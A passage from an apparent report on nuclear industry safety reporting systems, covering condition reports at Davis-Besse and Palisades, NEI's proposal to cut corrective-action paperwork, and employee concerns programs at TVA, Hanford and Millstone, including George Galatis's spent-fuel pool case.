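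At that rate, filing a report is ordinary. If everybody on the technician's crew has reported a leaking fitting or a missing tag this year, her foreman will probably treat the weld report as paperwork. At a plant where people report only serious trouble, the same report would look like an accusation, and she would have to decide whether to make one. This argument is based more on common sense than on measurement.

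Where workers routinely file condition reports, retaliation for an ordinary report is probably both rarer and harder to prove. A foreman has little reason to single out one author among many. If he does cut a technician's overtime for filing a report, the contractor can point to coworkers who filed reports and kept theirs as evidence that her report did not contribute to the cut.

The total number of condition reports is, by itself, a weak measure of fear. It can fall because the equipment has improved, because managers have started discouraging trivial reports, or because workers have given up on reporting. The mechanics with the sticking valve filed many reports before they stopped.

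### Authors and their names

The system works best for facts about equipment. A worker takes little risk in signing a report about a leaking pump, but much more in signing one that says a supervisor told the crew to skip an inspection, because the worker is then accusing a named person in front of the whole plant. Some plants accept unsigned reports, though a rise in them can be a warning sign. A worker with a concern about a supervisor's conduct may do better with the ECP.

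### Boric acid at Davis-Besse

Workers can also report a problem openly and accurately and still get no useful response, as happened for years at Davis-Besse. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks out and evaporates, the acid stays behind and can rapidly corrode carbon steel under some conditions. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found a cavity that went all the way through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel liner, about 0.3 inches thick on average, was holding in the reactor's pressure.

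The plant's staff had been reporting the signs since at least 1996. The table draws on FENOC's investigation and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* from later in 2002.

| Year | What staff reported | What the plant did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-colored acid deposits on the vessel head, of which they could inspect only 50–60% | Kept the report open for nearly three years, then closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid would not corrode the head |
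| 1998 | More deposits, some of them brown | Blamed old leaks from flanges above the head |
| 1999 | Iron oxide (rust) in the filters of the radiation monitors that help detect leaks | Installed temporary air filters and planned a search for leaks, but never established where the rust came from |
| 2000 | Heavy red-brown deposits, with leakage that was new since the last refueling | Ranked the report "Routine", blamed the flanges and did not evaluate corrosion |
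| 2000 | Acid on the head and on the insulation above it | Ranked the report "Routine" and closed it, stating that cleaning had removed the deposits and revealed no damage |
| 2001 | Acid still clogging the monitors' filters | Discussed a plan to find the leak but assigned no action to make sure it happened |

The two reports from 2000 show most clearly how the system failed. The engineer who described the heavy deposits attached a checklist recommending a detailed inspection. An operations reviewer then split the problem so that one report would cover the leaking flanges and the other the acid's effect on the head. The response to the flange report did not mention corrosion. The response to the other described the head as clean, but a video of the cleaning showed deposits remaining near the center, the hardest area to see. FENOC admitted that a supervisor had signed off on a condition report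 that did not satisfactorily address the issue.

Criterion XVI requires a licensee to find the cause only for significant conditions, so the "Routine" ranking meant that nobody had to work out why the deposits were red, or why they kept growing in years when the flanges leaked little or not at all. FENOC concluded that both reports should have been ranked higher.

The staff who closed the reports relied on assumptions that much of the industry shared. Since 1993, the industry and the NRC had thought that inspections would reveal a leaking nozzle well before the acid did serious damage. They also expected acid on a hot vessel head to dry into harmless crystals. The plant used these assumptions to close condition reports that contained evidence against them.

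Nobody connected the reports. Between November 1998 and May 2001, staff also cleaned boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times, until they were planning other maintenance around the job. FENOC thought that reviewing all these signs together might have alerted managers that the head was leaking. The NRC task force also blamed the agency for failing to combine the information it had about the plant.

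### Unwritten reports at Palisades

Holtec is preparing to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022. On two days in February 2026, sensors there showed elevated airborne radioactivity in a work area. According to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure*, NRC inspectors found that staff took some precautions but repeatedly failed to tell the radiation protection manager when they should have. Staff also did not write condition reports when the work reached the plant's stop-work criteria, the levels at which a crew has to halt.

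NRC inspectors recorded two violations in *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), published on August 31. The plant failed to carry out its radiation protection program during work with high levels of alpha contamination, which is dangerous mainly if inhaled or swallowed, and failed to assess the internal doses of several workers. The NRC classed the first violation under problem identification and resolution, rated both as having very low safety significance, and did not fine the company. Palisades said it had analyzed the root cause and strengthened its procedures and staffing, and that no worker had come near the federal dose limits.

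Reaching a stop-work limit should be one of the easiest things to report, because the limit is a number and staff don't have to judge whether the problem is too trivial. If they failed to file these reports, they may well have failed to file others that required more judgment. Possible explanations include fear, unfamiliar procedures, and the pressure of a restart that was running nearly a year late. Whatever the reason, a screening committee cannot rank problems that nobody reports, and those problems will not show up in any trend.

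### The campaign to cut the paperwork

By 2016 the industry thought that its corrective action programs had become too burdensome. In a bulletin to its members, *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, the trade group NEI promised greater efficiency from dropping some administrative requirements. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Reliability*, it then called on plants to adopt common practices and tools. In May 2017 it sent the NRC a draft technical report, NEI 16-07, for information only. NEI maintained that the draft was consistent with NRC requirements and would make workers better at identifying and addressing problems, according to the NRC's *Receipt of Nuclear Energy Institute Draft Technical Report NEI 16-07* (2017).

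The argument for cutting back on reports is that even trivial ones take time. If each of 3,500 reports a year takes two hours to read, rank, assign and close, a plant needs 7,000 hours to process them, the work of three or four people, not counting repairs. Engineers who are busy answering minor reports have less time for important ones. Davis-Besse gives this argument some support, since the NRC task force listed "strained engineering resources" among the plant's problems.

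NEI proposed in its draft that plants could send some conditions adverse to quality to other approved processes without entering them in the corrective action program. NEI had not asked for the NRC's approval, but the staff reviewed the draft and set out their concerns in *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft* (2017). They warned that spreading these conditions across other processes could make trends and backlogs harder for both the licensee and the NRC to see. They added that Appendix B would still apply to each condition wherever the licensee tracked it.

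The draft also reserved root cause analysis for significant conditions that were high risk and had an unclear or complex cause. The staff replied that without an adequate analysis, a licensee might fail to correct the cause, which Criterion XVI requires for every significant condition. They also objected to letting a plant only limit the consequences of a significant condition that was impractical to eliminate, because the criterion requires action to prevent repetition. The NRC did not endorse or reject the draft, and said it would continue to check the programs through inspections. A 2026 text of the NRC's inspection procedure budgets 64 to 81 hours per site for a team inspection once every three years.

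Workers' willingness to speak depends a lot on who sorts the reports. If the technician still files everything in one place and staff decide afterwards where it goes, the change could even help her, because she might get an answer sooner. If she has to choose the right process herself, or hears that managers want fewer low-value reports, she has a new reason to keep quiet. It is also hard to tell in advance which reports have little value. For example, Davis-Besse ranked both of its reports on the vessel head from the year 2000 "Routine".

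The NRC's July 2026 proposal on quality assurance could change the legal basis of these programs at some plants. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that companies that meet certain conditions could follow a new Appendix T instead of Appendix B. Its requirements would vary with the importance of the equipment to safety, and the NRC could drop its oversight of suppliers where it thought this appropriate. Plants that stay with Appendix B would keep Criterion XVI. At a plant that switched, the company's duty to deal with a missing weld record would depend on what Appendix T requires for corrective action and on how important the company judged the pipe to be. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that he aimed for the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

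## How employee concerns programs work and how independent they are

A worker who takes a concern to an employee concerns program (ECP) instead of filing a condition report has to decide how much to trust the program, because it is usually part of the same company as the managers she is complaining about. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) thought its workers trusted it so little that it hired outsiders to hear their concerns.

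### The Watts Bar interviews

In April 1985, as TVA was preparing to load fuel into the first reactor at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the NRC and several members of Congress told the utility that employees were bringing them safety complaints about the plant because they feared retaliation if they talked to plant officials. TVA's board wanted a program that would hear every concern. TVA (1987), in a review of its concerns programs, said that none of its existing groups had enough people to start one quickly.

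The board hired an outside contractor, Quality Technology Company (QTC), to interview the workforce. An NRC document, *Inspection of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (1985), reported plans for about 5,000 interviews. QTC's interviewers asked employees whether they had any concerns about safety or their working environment, wrote down the answers and gave each concern a number. Only the employee and a few QTC staff knew whose number it was. Some workers suspected that QTC's telephones were tapped, but regular checks found no wiretaps.

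By February 1986 TVA had more than 5,800 concerns to address, more than one for each person QTC was supposed to interview, although some came from TVA's other sites. Employees could raise anything they thought unsafe, unjust, inefficient or inappropriate, so the files mixed doubts about welds with complaints about supervisors. TVA first tried to answer each concern individually but soon decided this was "hopelessly inefficient".

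The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) set up a task group to sort employees' concerns by issue. According to the performance plan for TVA's nuclear program, review groups handled eight categories, including welding and quality assurance. The groups looked for the causes of recurring problems and asked line managers to propose remedies. If a group and the managers disagreed about a remedy, the senior vice president for nuclear power decided. TVA's inspector general handled the ninth category, which covered intimidation, harassment and misconduct.

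The results filled 107 subcategory reports. Grouping similar concerns could reveal a problem that affected several plants, but it was slow and impersonal for the workers. Workers who had expected a reply from QTC now had to wait for a report on all similar concerns, and TVA had difficulty telling them about the change because it did not know their names.

The ninth category contained 775 concerns, and the inspector general's office could investigate 389 of them. It found 72% of those invalid or unsupported by evidence, so at most about 110 had some support. But workers can be afraid even where retaliation is uncommon. Before 1986, Watts Bar's construction managers had a policy of suspending or firing anyone who broke quality procedures, even a worker who reported his own honest mistake. Many craft workers came to believe that reporting any quality problem could cost them their jobs.

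### How the offices spread

Other utilities already had concerns programs by 1986, since TVA's reviewers consulted some of them. The NRC's growing interest in these programs led it to write a temporary instruction on them for its inspectors in 1993. In a June 1997 inspection procedure, it observed that some licensees had well-established programs while others had none, and that existing programs ranged from informal to very well defined. DOE went further and required its own offices to have concerns programs. Its 2001 order on these programs replaced one from February 1999.

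Both documents are appendices to Goeckner (2005), *Affidavit of Julie A. Goeckner*. Goeckner managed DOE's concerns program at Hanford until June 2002 and wrote the affidavit to persuade the NRC that such programs depend on confidentiality.

The nuclear industry has its own guide, NEI 97-05, which its trade group revised in January 2002. In 2004, industry representatives argued that this guide made NRC guidance unnecessary. NRC staff compared it with their own draft in a Federal Register notice and found that NEI 97-05 contained important elements but focused on the ECP itself and, unlike the NRC's draft, did not cover how a company could detect and prevent retaliation.

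### From intake to appeal

Suppose the technician with the missing weld record also heard her foreman tell the crew that nobody would ever ask about the inspection. She can document the missing record in a condition report, but she doesn't want to accuse him there, so she goes to the licensee's ECP.

An employee may be able to walk in, telephone, leave a note in a drop box or meet the staff away from the plant. In its 2005 guidance, the NRC advised that the office be easy to find but not so visible that everyone notices who goes in. The staff write down the employee's concern and should send back an acknowledgment describing it, so that the employee can correct any misunderstanding. Under the 1997 inspection procedure, NRC inspectors were to check that ECP staff formally documented every safety concern and did not just settle it over the telephone.

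If a worker asks for confidentiality, the staff should explain its limits. Goeckner's affidavit includes the form that DOE's nuclear waste office used. Workers who signed it accepted that the program did not advocate for them or their employer, and that it would protect their identity only as far as the law allowed. They could lose this protection by doing something likely to reveal who they were. The program could act quickly on an imminent hazard, retaliation or a possible violation of law, and had to tell workers if it could no longer keep their names secret.

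If the contractor later wants to fire the technician, the ECP's secrecy will make it harder for her to prove that the contractor knew about her concern. Workers who signed DOE's form therefore agreed that the program manager could contact their employer if it proposed to punish them, to check whether their concern was the reason.

The staff also need to find out quickly whether the plant is safe. Under the NRC's guidance, a concern brought to an ECP should get the same safety checks as a condition report. The ECP can file a condition report on the missing record, without her name, while it looks into the foreman's remark. Criterion XVI, which requires conditions adverse to quality to be corrected, applies to the weld whichever office hears about it.

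A welding engineer can find out whether the weld is sound, but someone who knows how to interview witnesses should investigate the foreman's conduct. DOE's 2001 order distinguished between referring a concern, where another office investigates and reports back to the ECP, and transferring it, where the other office takes over completely. After a transfer, the ECP is no longer responsible for getting the worker an answer. The order also required an organization other than her immediate supervisor's to investigate, unless she agreed otherwise.

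NRC inspectors looked for programs to acknowledge a worker's concern, give an update during the review and report the result. The NRC thinks the best arrangements also let an anonymous worker find out what happened. But if a technician reports a foreman, the company may not be able to tell the technician everything about him, because the foreman has a right to privacy too.

Some companies let workers appeal an answer that does not satisfy them. Workers at Watts Bar could reject a written answer and send it back through QTC with their reasons. QTC's interviewers estimated that workers returned fewer than 5% of the answers, but this does not necessarily mean that the rest were satisfied. One worker who thought his answer was inadequate refused to explain why, partly because he feared retaliation and partly because he thought TVA would do nothing.

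ECP staff also interview people who are leaving. In one exit interview, a TVA employee said that even departing workers would not raise concerns, because they feared TVA would not rehire them.

A typical ECP receives far fewer concerns than a plant's corrective action program. In its 1997 procedure, the NRC told inspectors to examine 10 to 20 safety-related concerns from the previous two years, which suggests it expected most programs to have at least ten. A plant that wrote condition reports at Davis-Besse's rate would have produced about 7,000 in two years. Receiving few concerns is not necessarily a bad sign, but managers can then more easily guess who visited the office.

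### Who supervises the program

An ECP can be independent in one respect and not in another. Its manager may report to the chief executive but have to rely on the plant's engineers for every answer, or its staff may guard their files carefully while the company's lawyers decide what the program can investigate.

TVA tried two very different arrangements within a year.

| | QTC's program, 1985–86 | TVA's own ECP, from February 1986 |
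|---|---|---|
| Who received concerns | An outside contractor | TVA employees at each major nuclear site |
| Who supervised the program | The Nuclear Safety Review Staff, which reported to the general manager and the board | The manager of nuclear human resources |
| Who investigated | QTC, the safety review staff or line managers | The ECP's site representatives |
| Access to senior managers | Through the safety review staff | Directly to the senior vice president for nuclear power on serious safety concerns |

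TVA argued that the new arrangement was better because one group would receive, investigate and resolve concerns, and because the managers responsible for a plant's safety should also be responsible for hearing about its problems. The argument has some force, because under the old arrangement line managers sometimes received a form with too little detail to investigate and had to send questions to QTC, which then had to find the worker.

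Representative John Dingell, who chaired a House subcommittee investigating TVA, asked the NRC in March 1986 about claims that removing QTC was a backward step. The NRC replied that some people would probably see it that way until the new program had proved itself. It agreed in principle with TVA's plan. Although it had not surveyed employees, it had the impression that they had been more open with QTC than they would have been with a TVA group. Commissioner Asselstine added that he was not satisfied with the staff's answers to Dingell, and that intimidation at TVA was continuing and had so far gone unpunished.

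The utility was also replacing its Nuclear Safety Review Staff with a group that reported to the manager of nuclear power. After both changes, a worker with a concern about nuclear managers would usually have to take it to somebody who worked for them. The main exception was TVA's new inspector general, who reported to the board and had a telephone hotline. The NRC told Dingell that it had no rule requiring a utility's board or chief executive to have a source of information independent of the top nuclear manager.

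In a TVA survey in May 1986, more than 65% of the 972 employees who responded said they had more trust in management and the employee concerns program than before. While 85% said they would take a concern to their immediate supervisor, only 71% said they would trust higher management. The true figures may have been lower, because TVA ran the survey itself soon after a period in which workers had been afraid to talk to it.

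### Who sees the files

QTC kept its files from TVA under its contract, and when the contract ended it gave copies to the NRC. This protected workers' names but delayed repairs. QTC said confidentiality agreements had prevented it from giving TVA the files on many technical issues, some of which might have affected safety. The NRC had to remove anything that could identify a worker and then pass the records to TVA's inspector general, who screened them again before the task group could start work.

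Most ECPs keep their own files. In 1997, NRC inspectors were to check that a licensee kept these files in a secure place accessible only to internal auditors, ECP staff and "authorized management". That last group could include almost any manager, so a worker concerned about confidentiality could ask which managers have access.

Outsiders may also ask to see the files. Goeckner wrote her affidavit during an NRC proceeding about DOE's planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. She argued that DOE should not have to publish its concerns files even with the names removed, because the details could reveal who had complained, and workers would then stop coming forward. Her argument is persuasive for individual files. But outsiders cannot find an ECP's mistakes without examining its files, which is why NRC inspectors had access to them.

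Careless record-keeping can also weaken confidentiality. In 2006 the Tennessee Valley Authority's Office of the Inspector General reviewed closed files and found that the program at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had promised four workers confidentiality but could not locate their signed agreements. The workers had phoned instead of coming in to sign the form.

### Who can order a repair

Very few ECPs can order engineers to fix anything. Watts Bar workers learned this when they discovered that TVA's managers were writing many of the answers to their concerns. Many workers felt betrayed because they had assumed that QTC would investigate everything without any TVA employee knowing about it. Only 23% of the employees TVA's reviewers interviewed in 1986 understood what QTC did or how they would get an answer.

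The reviewers concluded that QTC had not revealed any worker's identity and blamed poor communication. That was probably part of the problem, but better communication would not have solved it. A worker who reports a bad weld to QTC because he distrusts the welding managers has good reason to be disappointed if those managers decide whether the weld is bad, even if they never learn his name.

An ECP doesn't need authority over repairs if it can keep a case open until it is satisfied and take disputes to someone senior to the manager concerned. TVA's review groups could do this. DOE's 2001 order allowed a program to close a case before the problem was fixed, as long as the responsible office had agreed to fix it and someone was tracking the work. According to Goeckner, the concerns program at Yucca Mountain checked for itself that corrective actions were complete.

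### Whether lawyers run the investigation

Companies have legitimate reasons to involve their lawyers, because a worker's complaint about a supervisor may turn into a lawsuit. In 2004 commenters objected when the NRC suggested that companies look at legal files when assessing their work environment, since this could compromise lawyer-client confidentiality. The NRC changed its guidance to recognize the problem.

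If lawyers direct an ECP investigation, the company may claim legal privilege over the findings and refuse to share them with the worker or the NRC. The lawyers also owe their duty to the company, which may want to limit its liability. NRC staff never proved their charge that TVA's legal investigation of Erin Henderson's complaint was a cover for retaliation, but an investigator who did not defend the company in court would have been less open to that accusation.

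One solution is for the ECP to investigate the safety concern and report to the worker, while lawyers separately advise the company on its legal position.

### The lawsuit at Hanford

ECP staff may also need protection, because their work involves giving managers unwelcome news. At Hanford, Hayley Phillips was the concerns coordinator for a subsidiary of Bechtel National that is helping to build a plant to treat the site's radioactive waste. Her lawsuit against Bechtel and two other companies involves almost every question about independence. The allegations below are hers, as Cary reported them. The companies had not yet answered them in court, and Bechtel says it does not tolerate retaliation.

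Phillips started the job in October 2022, interviewing workers who raised concerns and assisting investigators. She alleges that the program substantiated several cases of time card fraud that the company did not report to DOE's inspector general, although DOE requires contractors to report substantiated fraud. When she told a senior manager that such cases were increasing, he allegedly replied that the company "cannot have any more" of them and said that workers should take suspected fraud to him or the lawyers. She also alleges that a company attorney told managers and human resources staff to send possible fraud cases to the legal department and not to inform the ECP's manager.

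If this is true, the program could have failed even with a perfect reporting line and secure files, because managers and lawyers decided which concerns reached it.

In November 2023 the company fired Phillips. She says she was investigated by a manager whose conduct and bias she had reported two days before the investigation began. Within three months of the firing, the company merged the program into the one for the whole waste treatment plant, though she had told managers that this might discourage workers from reporting concerns. The merger could also have been an ordinary reorganization, and a larger program might be harder for one manager to influence.

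One of the company's stated reasons for firing her was a breach of confidentiality, which any good program would treat as serious, since workers won't talk to an office that gossips about them. But ECP staff are easy to accuse of this because their job requires them to discuss sensitive complaints with managers, and outsiders can't easily judge the accusation because the files are confidential. A company could reduce the problem by having someone outside site management, such as an inspector general or a board committee, review any proposal to discipline ECP staff.

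TVA's inspector general found that 75% of the ECP staff did not feel safe raising concerns, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*.

### The NRC's process for its own staff

The NRC has a separate channel, the Differing Views Program, for its own employees who disagree with a technical decision. An employee who objects to a position that is still under review can use the nonconcurrence process. If the agency has already adopted the position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion. Staff are encouraged to settle disagreements informally first, and Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that they use the formal process about ten times a year or less.

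The program serves a different purpose from an ECP. An engineer with a differing view disputes what known facts mean, and she wants her colleagues to know her argument and respond to it. A technician who goes to an ECP may know a fact that others don't, or that somebody is hiding, and may want nobody to know she went.

In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter targets for the program. Nonconcurrences had been taking 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15, depending on how significant the issue is. The target for differing professional opinions, which the agency had not always met, fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff will rank each dispute by its importance for safety, check whether the NRC has already dealt with the same issue, and assign people to work only on that dispute until it is finished.

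The changes respond to an executive order and to the ADVANCE Act, in which Congress told the NRC to keep the effect of differing opinions on its schedules in proportion to the opinions' importance for safety. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the disputes were not very significant and that the agency had been slow to resolve them. He said the reviews would be as thorough as before.

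Faster rulings could help employees who disagree, because a ruling that takes six months may come too late to change a decision. Taking reviewers off their other work is a sensible way to save time. But the NRC has tried the new process on only two nonconcurrences so far. They took an average of 7.5 business days, which shows how fast the process was but not whether the decisions were right. Twenty-one business days may be too short for a dispute that needs new calculations.

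Ranking the disputes first also carries a risk, because someone has to judge each dispute's importance before anyone has studied it. Davis-Besse's staff did this when they ranked the reports of acid on the reactor vessel head.

Nuclear companies could copy parts of this process. The NRC's 2005 guidance mentions a differing professional opinion process as one way for workers to appeal how their company resolved a concern. TVA's plan gave its ECP manager direct access to the senior vice president on such opinions. An engineer who thinks the company has misjudged a weld would probably do better with a formal technical review than with a confidential investigation.

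### Whether an ECP protects the worker or the company

Critics of ECPs argue that the programs let a company find out who is complaining and deal with the problem quietly before the NRC hears about it. They consider a confidential office with friendly staff more dangerous than a hostile supervisor, because workers tell the office things they would not tell the supervisor. Many employees at Watts Bar had a similar suspicion. When TVA laid off workers in late 1985, some thought it was punishing people who had talked to QTC.

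TVA's reviewers found no evidence that the company had dismissed workers for talking to QTC. Personnel records showed that it had used its retention rosters to choose whom to dismiss, and because QTC interviewed the whole workforce, talking to QTC did not mark anyone as a complainer. An office that waits for employees to visit does not offer this protection. However, TVA's reviewers were judging their own employer, and a company that wanted to punish complainers would be unlikely to record it.

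The better reply to the critics is that without an ECP, workers would often stay silent. Goeckner, who had experience running such a program, thought that without confidentiality workers would either not raise some concerns or raise them with less information. The NRC's impression that TVA's employees spoke more freely to QTC supports her view. Workers can also go to the NRC at any time, even after the ECP has answered them, so telling the company first does not prevent the agency from finding out. It does give the company time to prepare its defense, but also time to fix the problem.

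As critics point out, the company's interests and the worker's can diverge. An employee concerns program (ECP) that finds a bad weld serves both. If it finds that a vice president punished someone for reporting the weld, the company may face a fine and a lawsuit, but the worker still needs the investigator to put the finding in writing. A worker who already suspects a senior manager has more reason to go straight to the NRC or the Labor Department, especially because an ECP complaint does not extend the 180-day deadline for filing a retaliation claim.

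Managers have worried instead that workers could misuse the program. One Browns Ferry employee told QTC that a disgruntled worker could target a supervisor by filing many dubious concerns, each of which the supervisor would have to answer. An ECP can limit this by checking concerns before sending them on, and DOE's order allowed programs to close frivolous ones. But staff who are too quick to call a concern frivolous will lose the workers' trust.

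TVA's reviewers thought that a concerns program succeeds when it "makes itself redundant", because employees trust their managers again. They proposed to judge TVA's program partly by whether it received fewer new concerns. This measure is dangerous because workers also stop coming when they have given up on the program, and staff whose success depends on falling numbers have a reason to discourage visitors. The NRC's guidance suggests comparing the concerns raised inside the company with the allegations that reach the agency. If internal concerns fall while allegations to the NRC rise, workers have probably not regained their trust.

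The NRC can inspect an ECP, but it has little power to improve one. Under the 1997 procedure, inspectors had 60 to 80 hours for an inspection. They could not enforce the features the procedure listed, such as independent staff or an appeal process, and could report weaknesses only as observations. They could evaluate whether the company had corrected a safety problem and pass new allegations to the agency's regional office. They could not report that a plant had "no chilling effect" while a retaliation case was pending. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the ECP failed so badly that the company had to rebuild it under the NRC's supervision.

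## Millstone: an employee concerns program that failed and was rebuilt

Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut, had a concerns office years before the NRC made the plant's owner rebuild it. Northeast Utilities, which ran the site through a subsidiary, called the office the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program. In 1993 the program's director and two other managers, including the director of nuclear licensing, Richard Kacich, gave the company's views to an NRC team reviewing how the agency protected workers from retaliation, according to a transcript of the meeting. By then an engineer, George Galatis, had been telling the licensing staff for more than a year that one of the reactors was violating its license.

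### George Galatis and the fuel pool

Used reactor fuel stays hot, so plants keep it in a pool of water with its own cooling system. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* reported Galatis's claim that for 20 years the plant had moved all 580 of Unit 1's fuel assemblies into the pool during refueling, three times as many as the pool was authorized to hold.

He found the problem in March 1992 while ordering a part for the pool's cooling system. He needed to know how much heat the system had to remove, but the plant's safety report had no calculation for moving all the fuel into the pool. *Nuclear Warriors*, Time's March 1996 cover story, reported that the plant was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool that engineers had analyzed for 8 million. He spent the next three years trying to get the company to deal with the problem.

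| Whom Galatis told | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing staff | From March 1992 | They said they had analyzed the heat load but could not produce the documents |
| The company, in a memo | June 1992 | No action for three months |
| The company, on an internal violation form | About September 1992 | George Betancourt, a spent-fuel specialist, backed him in writing |
| Richard Kacich | January 1993 | A consultant, Holtec, agreed with him |
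| Eric DeBarba, a vice president | May 1993 | DeBarba set up a task force |
| The head of the nuclear group and the company president | October 1993 | Two more consultants agreed with him, the second in March 1994 |
| The NRC | April 1994 | He waited months, then filed again in writing |
| The NRC, in a public petition | August 1995 | After nine weeks, the agency told him it was outside the scope of the rule he had used |

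Galatis also seems to have tried the concerns program. A report in the NRC's files describes an engineer who told DeBarba that the task force was not addressing his spent-fuel concerns, then took them to the program and the NRC. The engineer's name is redacted, but the details match Galatis's case. If he went to the program at about the time he went to the NRC, he had already written to the company's president, so the program had hardly anyone more senior to appeal to.

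DeBarba told Time that this was a legitimate difference of professional opinion. He thought the consultants' calculations were too cautious and pointed out that the pool had never boiled. The company had a case about the danger. When the NRC later reviewed refueling at other plants, it judged the safety margins adequate, though nine sites with 15 reactors had to change their practices or license terms. But the company's own consultants had been telling it since 1993 that Galatis was right and Unit 1 was not complying with its license.

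Galatis told Time that his performance rating fell, that the company sent his personnel file to its lawyers, and that DeBarba offered to move him out of the nuclear group. DeBarba said he knew of no harassment. Less than a week after Betancourt supported Galatis in an interview with an NRC inspector in July 1995, a human resources officer told him he was not a team player and went over the company's termination policies, according to his account in Time. She called the account slanted. On August 1, DeBarba told Betancourt he was being reassigned.

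In July 1995 the company applied to change its license so that it could keep moving all the fuel. The application, which Galatis helped write, included the cooling improvements he had wanted for three years. He and a citizens' group called We the People then petitioned the NRC to reject the application, because he thought the company had knowingly broken its license and would keep operating unsafely unless the NRC punished it. According to the NRC, the petition asked the agency to revoke Unit 1's license until the plant complied, take enforcement action and hold a public hearing near the plant.

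Galatis had also lost faith in reporting privately to the NRC. An NRC investigator had discussed his allegations with the company, a disclosure the agency called an inadvertent breach of confidentiality. Galatis had found documents showing that NRC staff had known about the full offloads since at least 1987.

Galatis lost support at work because of his petition. After a senior vice president warned employees that antinuclear activists wanted to eliminate 2,500 jobs, a colleague with a daughter told Galatis he was taking food out of her mouth (Time).

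The NRC granted the license change in November 1995, two weeks after it turned down the petition. In December its inspector general reported that Unit 1 had been moving its fuel improperly for 20 years, and that NRC staff had known about the practice without realizing it was a violation. Galatis left in 1996 under a severance agreement (Christianity Today).

### What the 1996 reviews found

In January 1996 Northeast Utilities finished a study of its concerns program and concluded that the program had been ineffective and still was. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), which summarizes this study and later ones, managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns and found it hard to admit mistakes, and executives had never given the program enough support. Another company document from that year,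 which Time obtained, reported that 38% of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly.

In July, a second company team blamed senior executives for the nuclear program's decline and criticized an "arrogant" management style. In September, an NRC review group that looked back over ten years found that workers had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, a sign that the company was not resolving them itself. Workers also believed that managers who retaliated went unpunished.

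The company already knew about these problems. A task group had reported in August 1991 that employees and managers lacked mutual respect and trust, and an outside firm found in May 1995 that much of the old culture remained. The company repeatedly commissioned studies but failed to carry out their recommendations. For years the NRC had confirmed workers' complaints and penalized the company, but the complaints continued. An advisory council of the State of Connecticut faulted both the utility and the agency for failing to respond to workers' concerns in time.

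### The October 1996 order

By the end of March 1996 all three Millstone reactors had shut down, Unit 1 for refueling and the others because of equipment problems. The company's treatment of its workers did not cause any of the shutdowns. In June the NRC put the plant in its worst category, so no reactor could restart without a Commission vote, and in August it ordered an independent check of the plant's design.

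The order of October 24, 1996, also required the company, before restarting any reactor, to give the NRC a comprehensive plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them, and to start carrying it out. The company had to hire an independent organization, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. The overseer's staff could go anywhere on the site and investigate alleged harassment. They had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least quarterly, so the company could not edit their findings first. None of them could have previously worked on the activities they oversaw.

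If a worker brought a safety concern to the overseer, the overseer was to encourage the worker to report it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If the worker would do neither, the overseer had to report the concern to the NRC.

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included a former ECP coordinator from another plant and a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal. The firm's contract barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for a year after the order ended, so it would have less reason to please the company. The NRC did not approve Little Harbor's oversight plan until July 14, 1997, almost nine months after the order.

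### The new program

The company asked a task force of volunteers, including union members and contractors, to design the comprehensive plan. Its January 1997 report listed more than 130 action items, which the company began carrying out in February. The NRC's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998) describes the results in detail.

The old employee concerns program had three or four full-time staff. The new one had about 25 by April 1998, about 15 of them contractors with experience in such programs elsewhere. Staff kept workers' names confidential even when the workers had not asked them to. NRC evaluators who read 18 case files found the investigations unbiased and properly supported, though staff had closed one case too early.

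An Employee Concerns Oversight Panel, made up mostly of Millstone employees from different ranks, checked the ECP's work and reported to the president of the nuclear business. It surveyed about 300 people each quarter, and its agreement was needed for a restart. But most of its members served part-time until October 1997, so it could do little in its first few months.

The panel was more independent than the ECP. In December 1997 the company moved the ECP from the oversight department to a new work environment group under the vice president of operations. This created the same kind of conflict of interest as TVA's changes in 1986, though the panel and Little Harbor were both monitoring the program.

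All supervisors had to take training on the NRC's rule against retaliation, because the company had concluded that many did not know what the rule required. Work groups stopped work for an hour to discuss a video on raising concerns. Employees and contractors rated their managers on a scale from 1 to 8, and any manager who scored below 4 had to work on an improvement plan. The NRC read three plans and found their criticism of the managers candid.

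### The two valve contractors

In the summer of 1997, while Little Harbor was conducting its first interviews, managers disciplined two contractors who worked on the plant's motor-operated valves, raising suspicions of retaliation. Weeks earlier, in July, the company had disciplined current and former members of the training department, which led to allegations of discrimination.

Little Harbor investigated both cases and published its findings. The company decided that its action against the valve contractors had been inappropriate, reversed it and took steps to make up for it. NRC staff thought this showed that managers were now willing to admit mistakes. That view is fair, and the reversal was a change from how the company had treated Galatis. But the new ECP had been running for about six months and had not stopped the managers from acting in the first place.

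The company found that nobody senior had properly reviewed the discipline beforehand, so it created an Executive Review Board. Managers had to bring the board any proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal from duties or firing of an employee or contractor. The board also reviewed contractor layoffs, except those that came at the end of a planned job. It asked whether each action might be retaliation, and whether it might frighten other workers even if it was justified.

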